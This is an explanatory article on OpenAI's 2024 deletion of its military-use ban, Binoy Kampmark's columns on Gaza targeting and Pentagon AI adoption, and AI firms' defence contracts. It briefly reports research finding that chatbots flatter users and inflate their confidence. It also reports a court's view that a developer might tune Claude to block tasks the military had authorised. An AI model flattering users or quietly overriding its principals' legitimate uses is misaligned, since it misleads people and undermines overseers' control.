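# Binoy Kampmark on OpenAI's removal of its military ban and on AI companies' defence work

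## What did OpenAI change in January 2024?

In January 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, deleted the words "military and warfare" from the uses it forbade, removing a specific rule that outsiders could hold it to. The change is directly relevant to Binoy Kampmark's criticism of the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Kampmark teaches legal and dispute studies at RMIT University in Melbourne and researches war, diplomacy, international relations and law, according to his staff profile, RMIT University's *Binoy Kampmark*. He also contributes regularly to online publications such as CounterPunch, Eureka Street and Scoop.

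They were in OpenAI's usage policy, the rules the company publishes on what customers may do with its AI models. OpenAI writes, interprets and enforces these rules itself. In 2023 it reserved the right to ask customers to make changes, and to suspend or close their accounts after repeated or serious violations. It also revises the rules often, and the changelog at the foot of its *Usage policies* (2026) lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026.

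### The old and new wording

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and its list of examples named "military and warfare" as well as "weapons development". It separately prohibited "high risk government decision-making", with law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum as examples. An appendix to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) records both prohibitions. For that study, researchers checked each developer's rules, then put language models in charge of fictional countries in a war game.

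In the new text, OpenAI told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". It gave as examples promoting suicide or self-harm, developing or using weapons, injuring others or destroying property, and unauthorised activities that violate the security of a service or system. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the clause in full. OpenAI kept weapons on the list but removed "military and warfare" without adding anything of similar breadth.

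The old policy banned a field of activity, so a customer could ask whether a job was military. The customer now has to ask whether the job harms somebody, and the answer is far from obvious for most of an army's office work.

The old ban was less sweeping than the words "military" and "warfare" suggest, because they sat under a heading about physical harm. The list can be read as declaring all military activity high-risk, or as covering only military activity with a high risk of physical harm, which would exclude a good deal of desk work. The word "including", which introduces the list, favours the broad reading. But the war-game researchers, who had models choose between peace talks and nuclear strikes, reasoned in the narrower way. They concluded that their work did not seem to violate any developer's policy, mostly because nobody would deploy it in the real world and so it carried no significant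 risk of harm there.

The same appendix shows that Meta also prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" for its Llama 2 model, again under a heading about death or bodily harm. The passages it quotes from Anthropic's policy prohibited designing or using weapons and inciting violence but did not mention armed forces. After January 2024, OpenAI's position looked more like Anthropic's than Meta's.

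### How the deletion came to light

The news site The Intercept had been asking about the ban for months. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite imagery for the US military and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things a human analyst might miss. The Intercept asked OpenAI whether its rules allowed this. According to the site's article *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive, passed the question to a spokesperson, who sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. The article treated the rule as a clear prohibition on such work. OpenAI never confirmed that reading, and the examples it had listed under government decision-making covered police and borders but not intelligence agencies.

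The Intercept reported the deletion on 12 January 2024, two days after it happened. Its article, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, showed the old text beside the new and described the deletion as an unannounced part of a major rewrite of the whole page. OpenAI's changelog entry for 10 January records an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military.

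### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that everyday users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix described "Don't harm others" as broad but easily grasped. Felix declined to say whether it covered all military use, but repeated that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property.

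Felix gave a more specific reason in a later email, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon).

That work had begun five months earlier, on 9 August 2023, when the US government launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year DARPA contest in which teams use AI to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to lend expertise and make their models available to the contestants, who competed for almost $20 million in prizes, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023). The software was largely civilian, such as the code behind electric grids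 and transport systems. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that "it was not clear" whether its old ban on "military" use would have allowed such uses.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported an interview at Davos on 16 January in which Anna Makanju, then the company's vice president of global affairs, described the old rule more strongly, as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". Makanju said many people thought it would rule out uses that OpenAI considered good. Besides the DARPA contest, Makanju mentioned early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans.

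OpenAI's explanation supports an exception for defensive cybersecurity and health, but it does not account for dropping the whole phrase. Few people would want a rule against weapons to stop a company from repairing a power grid's software, and a company unsure of its own rule has good reason to redraft it. But OpenAI could have written the exception in one sentence. Felix's remark that the update gave the company "the ability to have these discussions" comes closer to explaining the removal, because discussions with the Pentagon could go well beyond software repair, as OpenAI's later defence contracts did.

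The rewrite also did not bring the promised clarity on this point. OpenAI would not say how far the ban on harm went, just as it had earlier declined to say how far the ban on military use went. In a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, a spokesperson included "communications surveillance" among the forbidden uses, but the harm clause does not contain that term.

### The first criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, a machine learning safety engineer who had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers, thought OpenAI's policy had shifted its emphasis from safety towards legality. Khlaaf told The Intercept that developing weapons and waging war are lawful to various extents, so a rule that relies on compliance with the law does little to restrain an army. Khlaaf also worried that the false information and biases in language models' output could add to civilian casualties in military operations.

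Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, objected to the timing and the vagueness. She said armed forces were by then using AI systems in targeting civilians in Gaza, which made it "a notable moment" to remove the words, and asked how OpenAI meant to enforce what was left. Enforcement was already a weak point, as The Intercept's review of customised chatbots on OpenAI's service suggested that US military personnel were using them to speed up paperwork.

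Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, made the most precise objection. She thought that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" would let OpenAI support the "operational infrastructures" of an armed force as long as nobody used its models to develop a weapon in the narrow sense. She called that distinction disingenuous because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

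Three months later, The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) described slides that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had shown at a Pentagon training seminar in October 2023, while the old ban was still in force. Microsoft proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate fire and troop movements. Microsoft said the Pentagon had not begun using DALL-E this way. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch and had sold nothing to the Department of Defense.

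The case supports Suchman, since a picture used to train a battle management system is not itself a weapon, though the system clearly serves combat. It also exposed a gap that OpenAI could not close by rewording its policy. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own policies, not OpenAI's, would apply if the Pentagon used OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract.

The dispute was about tasks that support killing, and none of the critics claimed that ChatGPT was about to kill anyone. The Intercept wrote that nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly do so directly. A worked example helps show which supporting tasks the rewrite affected.

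### One army office, four requests

Suppose an army office wants a language model to write software that tracks fuel and spare parts, summarise intelligence reports, rank possible targets for attack, and help design a munition.

| Job | Old wording (to 10 January 2024) | New wording (from 10 January 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics software | Open: military, but with little risk of physical harm | Permits it |
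| Intelligence summaries | Open, and nearer to a bar | Open, and nearer to permission |
| Target ranking | Bars it | Open |
| Munition design | Bars it | Bars it |

Both versions prohibit weapons development, so neither allows work on the munition. No clause in the new text prohibits logistics software unless it forms part of a weapon. Under the old text, the answer depends on how the heading is read. The office's fuel tracker is prohibited if "military and warfare" covers everything an army does, but probably allowed if the ban applies only where the risk of physical harm is high.

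Intelligence summaries are harder to judge, since a summary may inform a diplomatic note or an air strike. On either reading, the old wording would probably have banned a summary written for a strike. Under the new wording, much would depend on the summary's sources. OpenAI's statement about communications surveillance might rule out a digest of intercepted phone calls, but it would hardly rule out a digest of foreign newspapers.

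The deletion had the most effect on target ranking. The old text barred it on any reading, because it is military and carries an obvious risk of physical harm. The new text bars injuring others, which is better read as covering the choice of whom to attack first. But a supplier could reply that the model only sorts a list, while an officer picks the target and a crew fires the weapon. Khlaaf rejected that kind of argument because planning and battlefield assessment affect where forces deploy weapons. The new wording leaves the question open, and OpenAI did not resolve it in January 2024.

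OpenAI's policy rewrite moved logistics from doubtful to allowed, and targeting from forbidden to doubtful. Its examples of software repair and suicide prevention justify loosening the rules only for harmless work.

### What the policy provides now

OpenAI has revised the policy three times since. The October 2025 revision, preserved in a copy of *Usage policies* (2025), prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review and listed national security among the sensitive areas. The current version, which took effect on 20 November 2026, prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. It also prohibits use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". It does not restore the words "military and warfare". OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some restrictions case by case.

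For the terms of approval, the policy refers to principles that OpenAI published on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) explains that they apply to its existing work with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. Under these principles, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, decisions on the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. The principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations. OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, rather than a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI, within OpenAI's stated limits.

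Under these rules, the army office's fuel tracker now probably needs OpenAI's approval, which the January 2024 harm clause did not require. Its intelligence summaries probably need approval too, which OpenAI may give as long as they are not used for mass domestic surveillance.

OpenAI's principles now address target ranking, a question left unanswered in 2024. Targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", but OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the process. Under the principles, human judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and area of use, and the other constraints on the system, but they do not have to approve every action.

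OpenAI still forbids ordinary customers from using its products to design munitions. It is less certain whether an approved government partner may do so, because the principles do not list weapons development among the uses they rule out, and the policy does not specify which of its restrictions OpenAI may waive.

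## What has Kampmark written about AI companies and war?

Kampmark does not appear to have written a column about OpenAI's removal of its ban on "military and warfare" uses. He criticised military AI in an April 2024 column on Israel's war in Gaza and an October 2026 column on the Pentagon. Both mainly discuss how armed forces use AI, and only the second mentions the companies that supply it.

### Gaza and "Death by Algorithm"

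Kampmark published *Death By Algorithm* in Scoop three months after OpenAI changed its policy. The column attacks the idea that well-trained targeting software will make war precise, with fewer dead civilians and little need for human judgment. Kampmark calls this a "teasing illusion" and cites Israel's bombing of Gaza as a counter-example.

Nearly all his evidence comes from an investigation by the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. By their account, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) relied on it heavily in the first weeks of the war, when Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and possible targets for air strikes. An officer might spend as little as 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing. The army knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten, which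 would mean about 3,700 people if that rate held across the list.

A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked people to their family homes, which the IDF then bombed. Two of the officers said the army had decided it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative, and up to 100 for some senior officials.

Kampmark holds people, more than the software, responsible for the civilian casualties. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel used AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas. Kampmark preferred to speak of "willing, and reckless misidentification" by military personnel who consciously accepted enormous civilian casualties. He called the result "a technologically advanced form of mass murder". The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and described its tool as a database for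 cross-referencing intelligence. Kampmark reports the denial but plainly does not believe it.

If the officers' account is accurate, it supports the charge of recklessness well, because the army knew the error rate and still allowed approvals in seconds. "Murder" is harder to establish. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and each attack must be judged separately. A standing allowance of 20 deaths for a junior fighter is hard to reconcile with that rule, but Kampmark makes the charge of murder without working through the law.

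The column names no AI company, and Kampmark does not link Gaza to OpenAI's deletion, although Sarah Myers West had already done so in The Intercept. His account still weakens the defence that a target-ranking model only sorts a list. He writes that the officers in Gaza formally picked the targets but had 20 seconds to do so, which left them little room for judgment.

### The Pentagon and "Perilous Surrender"

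Two and a half years later, Kampmark (2026) argued in *Perilous Surrender* that the Pentagon had fallen for AI "at virtually every level of its operations". Kampmark thinks the Pentagon's new AI tools foreshadow "a broader surrender of the US military establishment to the machine". Middle East Monitor ran the column on 5 October, and two Australian sites ran it the next day.

Kampmark's column claims that the military is coming to depend on AI and that its people are ceasing to think for themselves. Most of the column's evidence concerns the military. It is a separate question whether AI companies have become militarised, so that their rules, products, revenue and staff serve armed forces. An army can depend heavily on a word processor without turning its maker into an arms company, and a company can devote itself to weapons that few soldiers ever use.

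Kampmark begins with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The Pentagon intends it for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Kampmark describes the launch as the start of "full-throated cognitive surrender" and quotes an email in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called it "a giant step toward mass AI adoption".

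Stronger lines from Hegseth's email would have served Kampmark better. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official Pentagon news story by Lopez, reports that Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and build the tool into their work immediately. Hegseth wrote that AI "should be your teammate" and part of "your battle rhythm every single day".

The platform had passed 1.7 million unique users by September 2026, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*. More than half of the intended users have at least tried it. The user count shows wide adoption but is weak evidence of dependence, because someone who logged in once counts the same as someone who drafts every memo there.

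On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for the department, and a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to its generative AI portal. Kampmark takes much of his description of them from DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. He writes that ChatGPT Mil keeps a long project's files and conversations in one place and offers a search function with detailed citations.

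These features are for office work. DefenseScoop reported that ChatGPT Mil was for "document-heavy" unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave filling out travel forms as an example. The models on the platform are cleared for sensitive data but not for classified data. An army gives up little by using a chatbot to fill out travel forms, though bad planning or logistics can kill people in a war.

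Kampmark also mentions DARPA's simulated air combat between AI agents and experienced pilots, which began before GenAI.mil existed. This is weak evidence of surrender, because a cautious air force would want to test AI agents in a simulator first.

### The "AI-first" memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum to senior leaders is much better evidence. The Department of War (2026) issued it on 9 January as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. On the first page, which Kampmark quotes, Hegseth wants AI to make American forces "more lethal and efficient" and orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force "from front to back". Kampmark asks why it should not also be AI-first sideways, above and below.

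The joke leaves out how the memorandum would do this. GenAI.mil is only one of seven projects Hegseth sets up in it. Another, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A third, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

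Hegseth also gives commanders a financial reason to use AI tools, even ones they doubt. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems face a budget review, and an AI system's future funding will depend partly on how much people use it. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

In the most telling sentence, Hegseth, the head of the department, writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth therefore accepts in advance that some of the department's AI will not behave as intended, because he considers delay more dangerous. The sentence supports Kampmark better than anything Kampmark quotes from the first page.

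The 2026 war with Iran is better evidence of the Pentagon's practice than a memorandum, which records what a minister wants, because organisations that large often do something else. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, conclude from the war that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven Smart System, a platform made by the defence contractor Palantir. The uses included "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

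Claude's role in Iran matters far more to Kampmark's argument than ChatGPT Mil does, because the work bore directly on whom to kill. It shows that commanders used AI for targeting in a major war, but not that they stopped checking the model's output, which surrender in Kampmark's sense also requires.

### Is "surrender" the right word?

"Cognitive surrender" is also a research term. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used it to name people's habit of relying on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The article also describes a Princeton paper on chatbots that flatter their users, which found that talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

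These findings make Kampmark's fear plausible. If people defer to a chatbot with nothing at stake, a tired analyst with a deadline may well do the same. But neither finding measures deference on GenAI.mil or in a command centre, and Kampmark doesn't offer a measurement either. In those settings, training and a second reviewer might reduce deference, while time pressure might increase it.

Annett and Giordano give a more cautious description in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the Pentagon's National Defense University. They believe the department's AI drive "signifies a reconfiguration of decision-making authority". On that view, authority moves within the institution, and people may keep or lose the decisions that matter most. The public evidence fits this better than a general surrender, though the memorandum does push towards surrender.

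In 2024 Kampmark blamed people for choosing to kill, and in 2026 he feared that people were giving way to machines. The two positions are consistent if giving way is also a choice, usually one that people make for their subordinates. In his account of Gaza, the army's leaders set the civilian allowances and let officers approve names in seconds, so an officer with a list had little left to decide. Kampmark saw this at the time, describing Lavender in his Scoop column as having "effectively subsumed the human element" while lending its results "a fictional human credibility". The officers also knew about the errors and approved the names anyway, which is very close to what the researchers mean by cognitive surrender.

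The tone of the columns is harder to reconcile. In 2024, writing about Gaza, Kampmark referred to "conscious acceptance". In 2026 he writes of an "intoxicating pursuit", of "alluring fetishes" and of the machine's "shamanistic potential", as though the Pentagon were under a spell. That would make it less to blame than if it had knowingly taken a risk. Hegseth's memorandum reads as though he weighed the risk, so Kampmark's argument about Gaza fits the Pentagon better than his 2026 argument does.

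### Does human accountability answer him?

Kampmark treats the Department of War's new software guidance, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), as a further sign of a "numbing trend", but gives the department some credit for acknowledging that human agency "remains fully accountable". Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the guidance on 31 August.

The concession is broader than the text of the guidance, which makes "developers and development teams" accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI has written or changed. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to security or safety. Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", review it much as they would human-written code, and record which models they used.

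For programmers, these rules are close to the opposite of surrender, but they have little to do with the use of force. Suppose the Pentagon builds a program that ranks targets. Under the guidance, the programmer should check the code, but nothing in it covers how long the officer who receives the ranking should spend on each name.

A different rule, the Department of Defense's standing directive *Autonomy in weapon systems*, covers weapons that act with some independence. It requires such a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Programs that only recommend targets to a person, the kind Kampmark wrote about in 2024, may fall outside both rules.

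Making someone accountable for a mistake does not necessarily prevent it, because a person can sign off on a machine's output without reading it and still be fully accountable. The rules can also be waived. The guidance includes a procedure for exceptions, and Hegseth's board can waive requirements that rest only on department policy. The guidance therefore answers Kampmark's concern about how the Pentagon writes software, but not his main worry.

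### What the column says about the companies

Kampmark writes less about the suppliers. He notes that Joe Larson, OpenAI's vice president and head of government, used to be a senior Pentagon official, and calls him an exponent of the "revolving door" between defence and civilian work. Larson had said that ChatGPT Mil combined powerful tools with "clear safeguards" and "meaningful human judgment". His appointment is relevant because a company's staff is part of its militarisation. But companies that sell to governments routinely hire former officials, and one appointment doesn't show how far OpenAI as a whole has changed.

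Kampmark's column is weakest on Anthropic. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which is meant to shut a supplier out of defence work. Kampmark calls this a "hiccup", and "a minor one in the scheme of things".

That is defensible as a statement about the military's demand for AI. The dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but The Intercept reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed to put their own tools on classified networks. Central Command also kept using Claude in the Iran war despite the ban. If anything, this strengthens Kampmark's case about dependence, because the Pentagon had just declared Claude a danger to national security and was still using it for targeting.

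The claim is wrong about the companies. Anthropic's refusal tested whether an AI developer could sell to the Pentagon and still enforce its own limits. The Pentagon had settled its position before the designation. In the January memorandum, Hegseth said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered officials to put an "all lawful purposes" clause, worded as "any lawful use", into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A vendor that signs such a clause gives up the power to refuse a lawful military use, even if its published policy forbids that use. This requirement is considerably more serious than OpenAI's deletion of two words in 2024.

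Kampmark then argues that, despite the dispute, the companies' contracts make their role clear, and he quotes a requirement to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". But the Pentagon signed the original agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, months before the dispute, so they cannot show that the relationship survived it. The later deals for classified networks do show that, at least for Google, OpenAI and xAI.

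The passage also has little to do with fighting. According to The Intercept, the companies were to predict the dangers their own future products might pose, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. That is mostly safety advice, although knowing what the next models can do also gives a military an advantage. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised OpenAI's rewrite in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the arrangement because she considers it a conflict of interest for companies to judge the risks of their own products. She also says their forecasts have been short on evidence and tend to emphasise risks that suit them. She is objecting to the companies' influence over the Pentagon rather than to their militarisation.

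Kampmark could have quoted far stronger language from the same documents. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", and the intended uses included warfighting. The Pentagon hoped the collaboration would refine the companies' models for areas including autonomous systems. An amendment from February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work alongside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

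## Have AI companies been militarised since 2024?

AI companies have moved much closer to the US military since January 2024. The leading developers have loosened their rules, and some of OpenAI's engineers can now work alongside combat commands. Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted contracts that let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, though OpenAI says its contract has firm exceptions. The financial evidence is the weakest, because the publicly recorded defence payments to OpenAI are tiny compared with its other income.

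### Looser rules

Three of OpenAI's competitors changed their rules within 13 months of OpenAI deleting its military ban. In June 2024 Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence, but it kept its ban on designing or using weapons. In November 2024 Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of Llama.

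Google went further in February 2025, dropping two promises instead of making exceptions to them. Both were in a list of uses it would not pursue, which it published in 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google had ruled out certain kinds of surveillance and technologies intended mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted by The Intercept.

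The best evidence against militarisation is that Anthropic and OpenAI still forbid ordinary customers from using their AI to develop weapons. But an exception for defence agencies covers the customers most likely to fight a war, and for them the contract terms matter more than a company's published usage policy.

### Small payments, close cooperation

In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American company that builds drones and other weapons, to improve systems that detect and stop hostile drones. The purpose was defensive, but OpenAI's models would help to run a weapon system. Lucy Suchman had expected the January rewrite of OpenAI's usage policy to allow this kind of support.

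OpenAI's technology was also reaching the military through other companies. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft and Palantir partnered in August 2024 to offer defence and intelligence agencies AI services for classified work, with OpenAI's GPT-4 central to the partnership.

In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means office work. OpenAI (2025) emphasised that work when it launched its government programme the same day, promising to help public servants "cut down on the red tape and paperwork". A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google and xAI.

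The headline sum of $200 million is misleading, because the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025) put OpenAI's revenue at the time at $10 billion a year, so the full $200 million would have been only 2% of that even if the Pentagon had spent it all within a year. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, hired OpenAI for $3.5 million of AI training. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, describes this as the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

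These figures are strong evidence that OpenAI doesn't depend on the military for its income. However, they may leave out classified spending, and the classified work has grown. OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. US Senator Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to Hegseth that he had released almost nothing about the agreements' terms.

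The 2025 contracts also provide for much closer cooperation than an ordinary software sale. The Intercept found that the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and threats to "inform development / release of technologies". The companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to run simulated crises with its staff. This is better evidence of militarisation than the payments, because even a small customer can influence a product by regularly telling the developers what it needs.

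### Soldiers, engineers and a human rights lead

OpenAI has recruited former senior defence officials. Paul Nakasone, former head of both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), joined its board in 2024. On 2 November 2026 the company announced it had hired Dan Driscoll, the former secretary of the US Army, as a senior counsellor on national security. Driscoll will mainly help American allies use AI, according to *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026).

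Driscoll had left the Pentagon in September after months of tension with Hegseth, so the appointment is weak evidence that Hegseth's Pentagon is steering OpenAI. The engineers OpenAI may send to combatant commands matter more, because they would help soldiers use its models in their daily work.

In June 2026, Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead, with a focus on military uses. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* that she told a conference that what armed forces might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night". Yager at first suspected that the company wanted her for its image, but she took the job after talking to employees, particularly younger ones who were worried about what they were building.

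Other OpenAI staff had doubts too. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company spent months considering whether employees would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. Armed forces rarely have to worry about such employee resistance at traditional arms manufacturers.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of who decides how the military uses a model. Anthropic was willing to do military work. In late 2024 it arranged to supply defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon, and in early 2026 it was the only AI company cleared to operate on the military's classified systems.

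Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI's growing power to monitor people. A model can combine scattered records of a person's location, finances and searches into a detailed picture of their life, and can do this for millions of people at once (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). Anthropic's leaders also feared that the military might use Claude where it was unreliable, which could endanger lives.

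The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful purposes" clause instead. Albergotti reports that Google and xAI accepted such terms for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the terms in February but supplied ChatGPT with its standard safeguards. Anthropic would not sign an amendment extending its work on classified networks unless the contract prohibited both uses.

Talks failed on Friday, 27 February. Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own classified agreement. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's stand earlier that day. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* reports that he later acknowledged the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

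Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California, finding that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not tell military contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

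On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. It allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar Anthropic's products from defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

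On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the government. The court had not decided by 20 November.

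Anthropic kept its limits on military use, which is the best evidence that an AI company can still refuse the military. It lost its Pentagon business as a result, and the appeals court's reasoning could make refusal harder for other companies. OpenAI also controls the safeguards on its models, so the Pentagon could raise the same fear about OpenAI if the two had a dispute.

Contractual limits also give a company little information about what the military is doing. An American air strike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. When a journalist asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, he said he did not know.

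### How firm are OpenAI's limits?

OpenAI says it obtained much the same protections that Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", under which the Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claims that its agreement has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

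The contract language OpenAI published is less absolute. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren points out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the department can rewrite it.

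Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits.

The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons has no date and refers to whatever law or policy requires human control. An unpublished clause may settle the matter, but Jain's objection is stronger on the published wording.

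OpenAI's technical safeguards are a better answer. The company runs its models on cloud servers rather than on drones or other devices, controls the filters itself and keeps security-cleared staff involved. This prevents some autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in the cloud. The arrangement would do much less to restrict software at a headquarters that chooses targets and sends them to a weapon.

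OpenAI strengthened the surveillance limits in its Pentagon contract after critics objected. US law lets government agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers, and Jain warned that analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that bars the Pentagon from deliberately tracking Americans, even with purchased data. The amendment addresses much of Jain's concern, but it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Warren has asked whether the agreements of 1 May allow incidental surveillance, in which an agency collects Americans' data while looking for something else.

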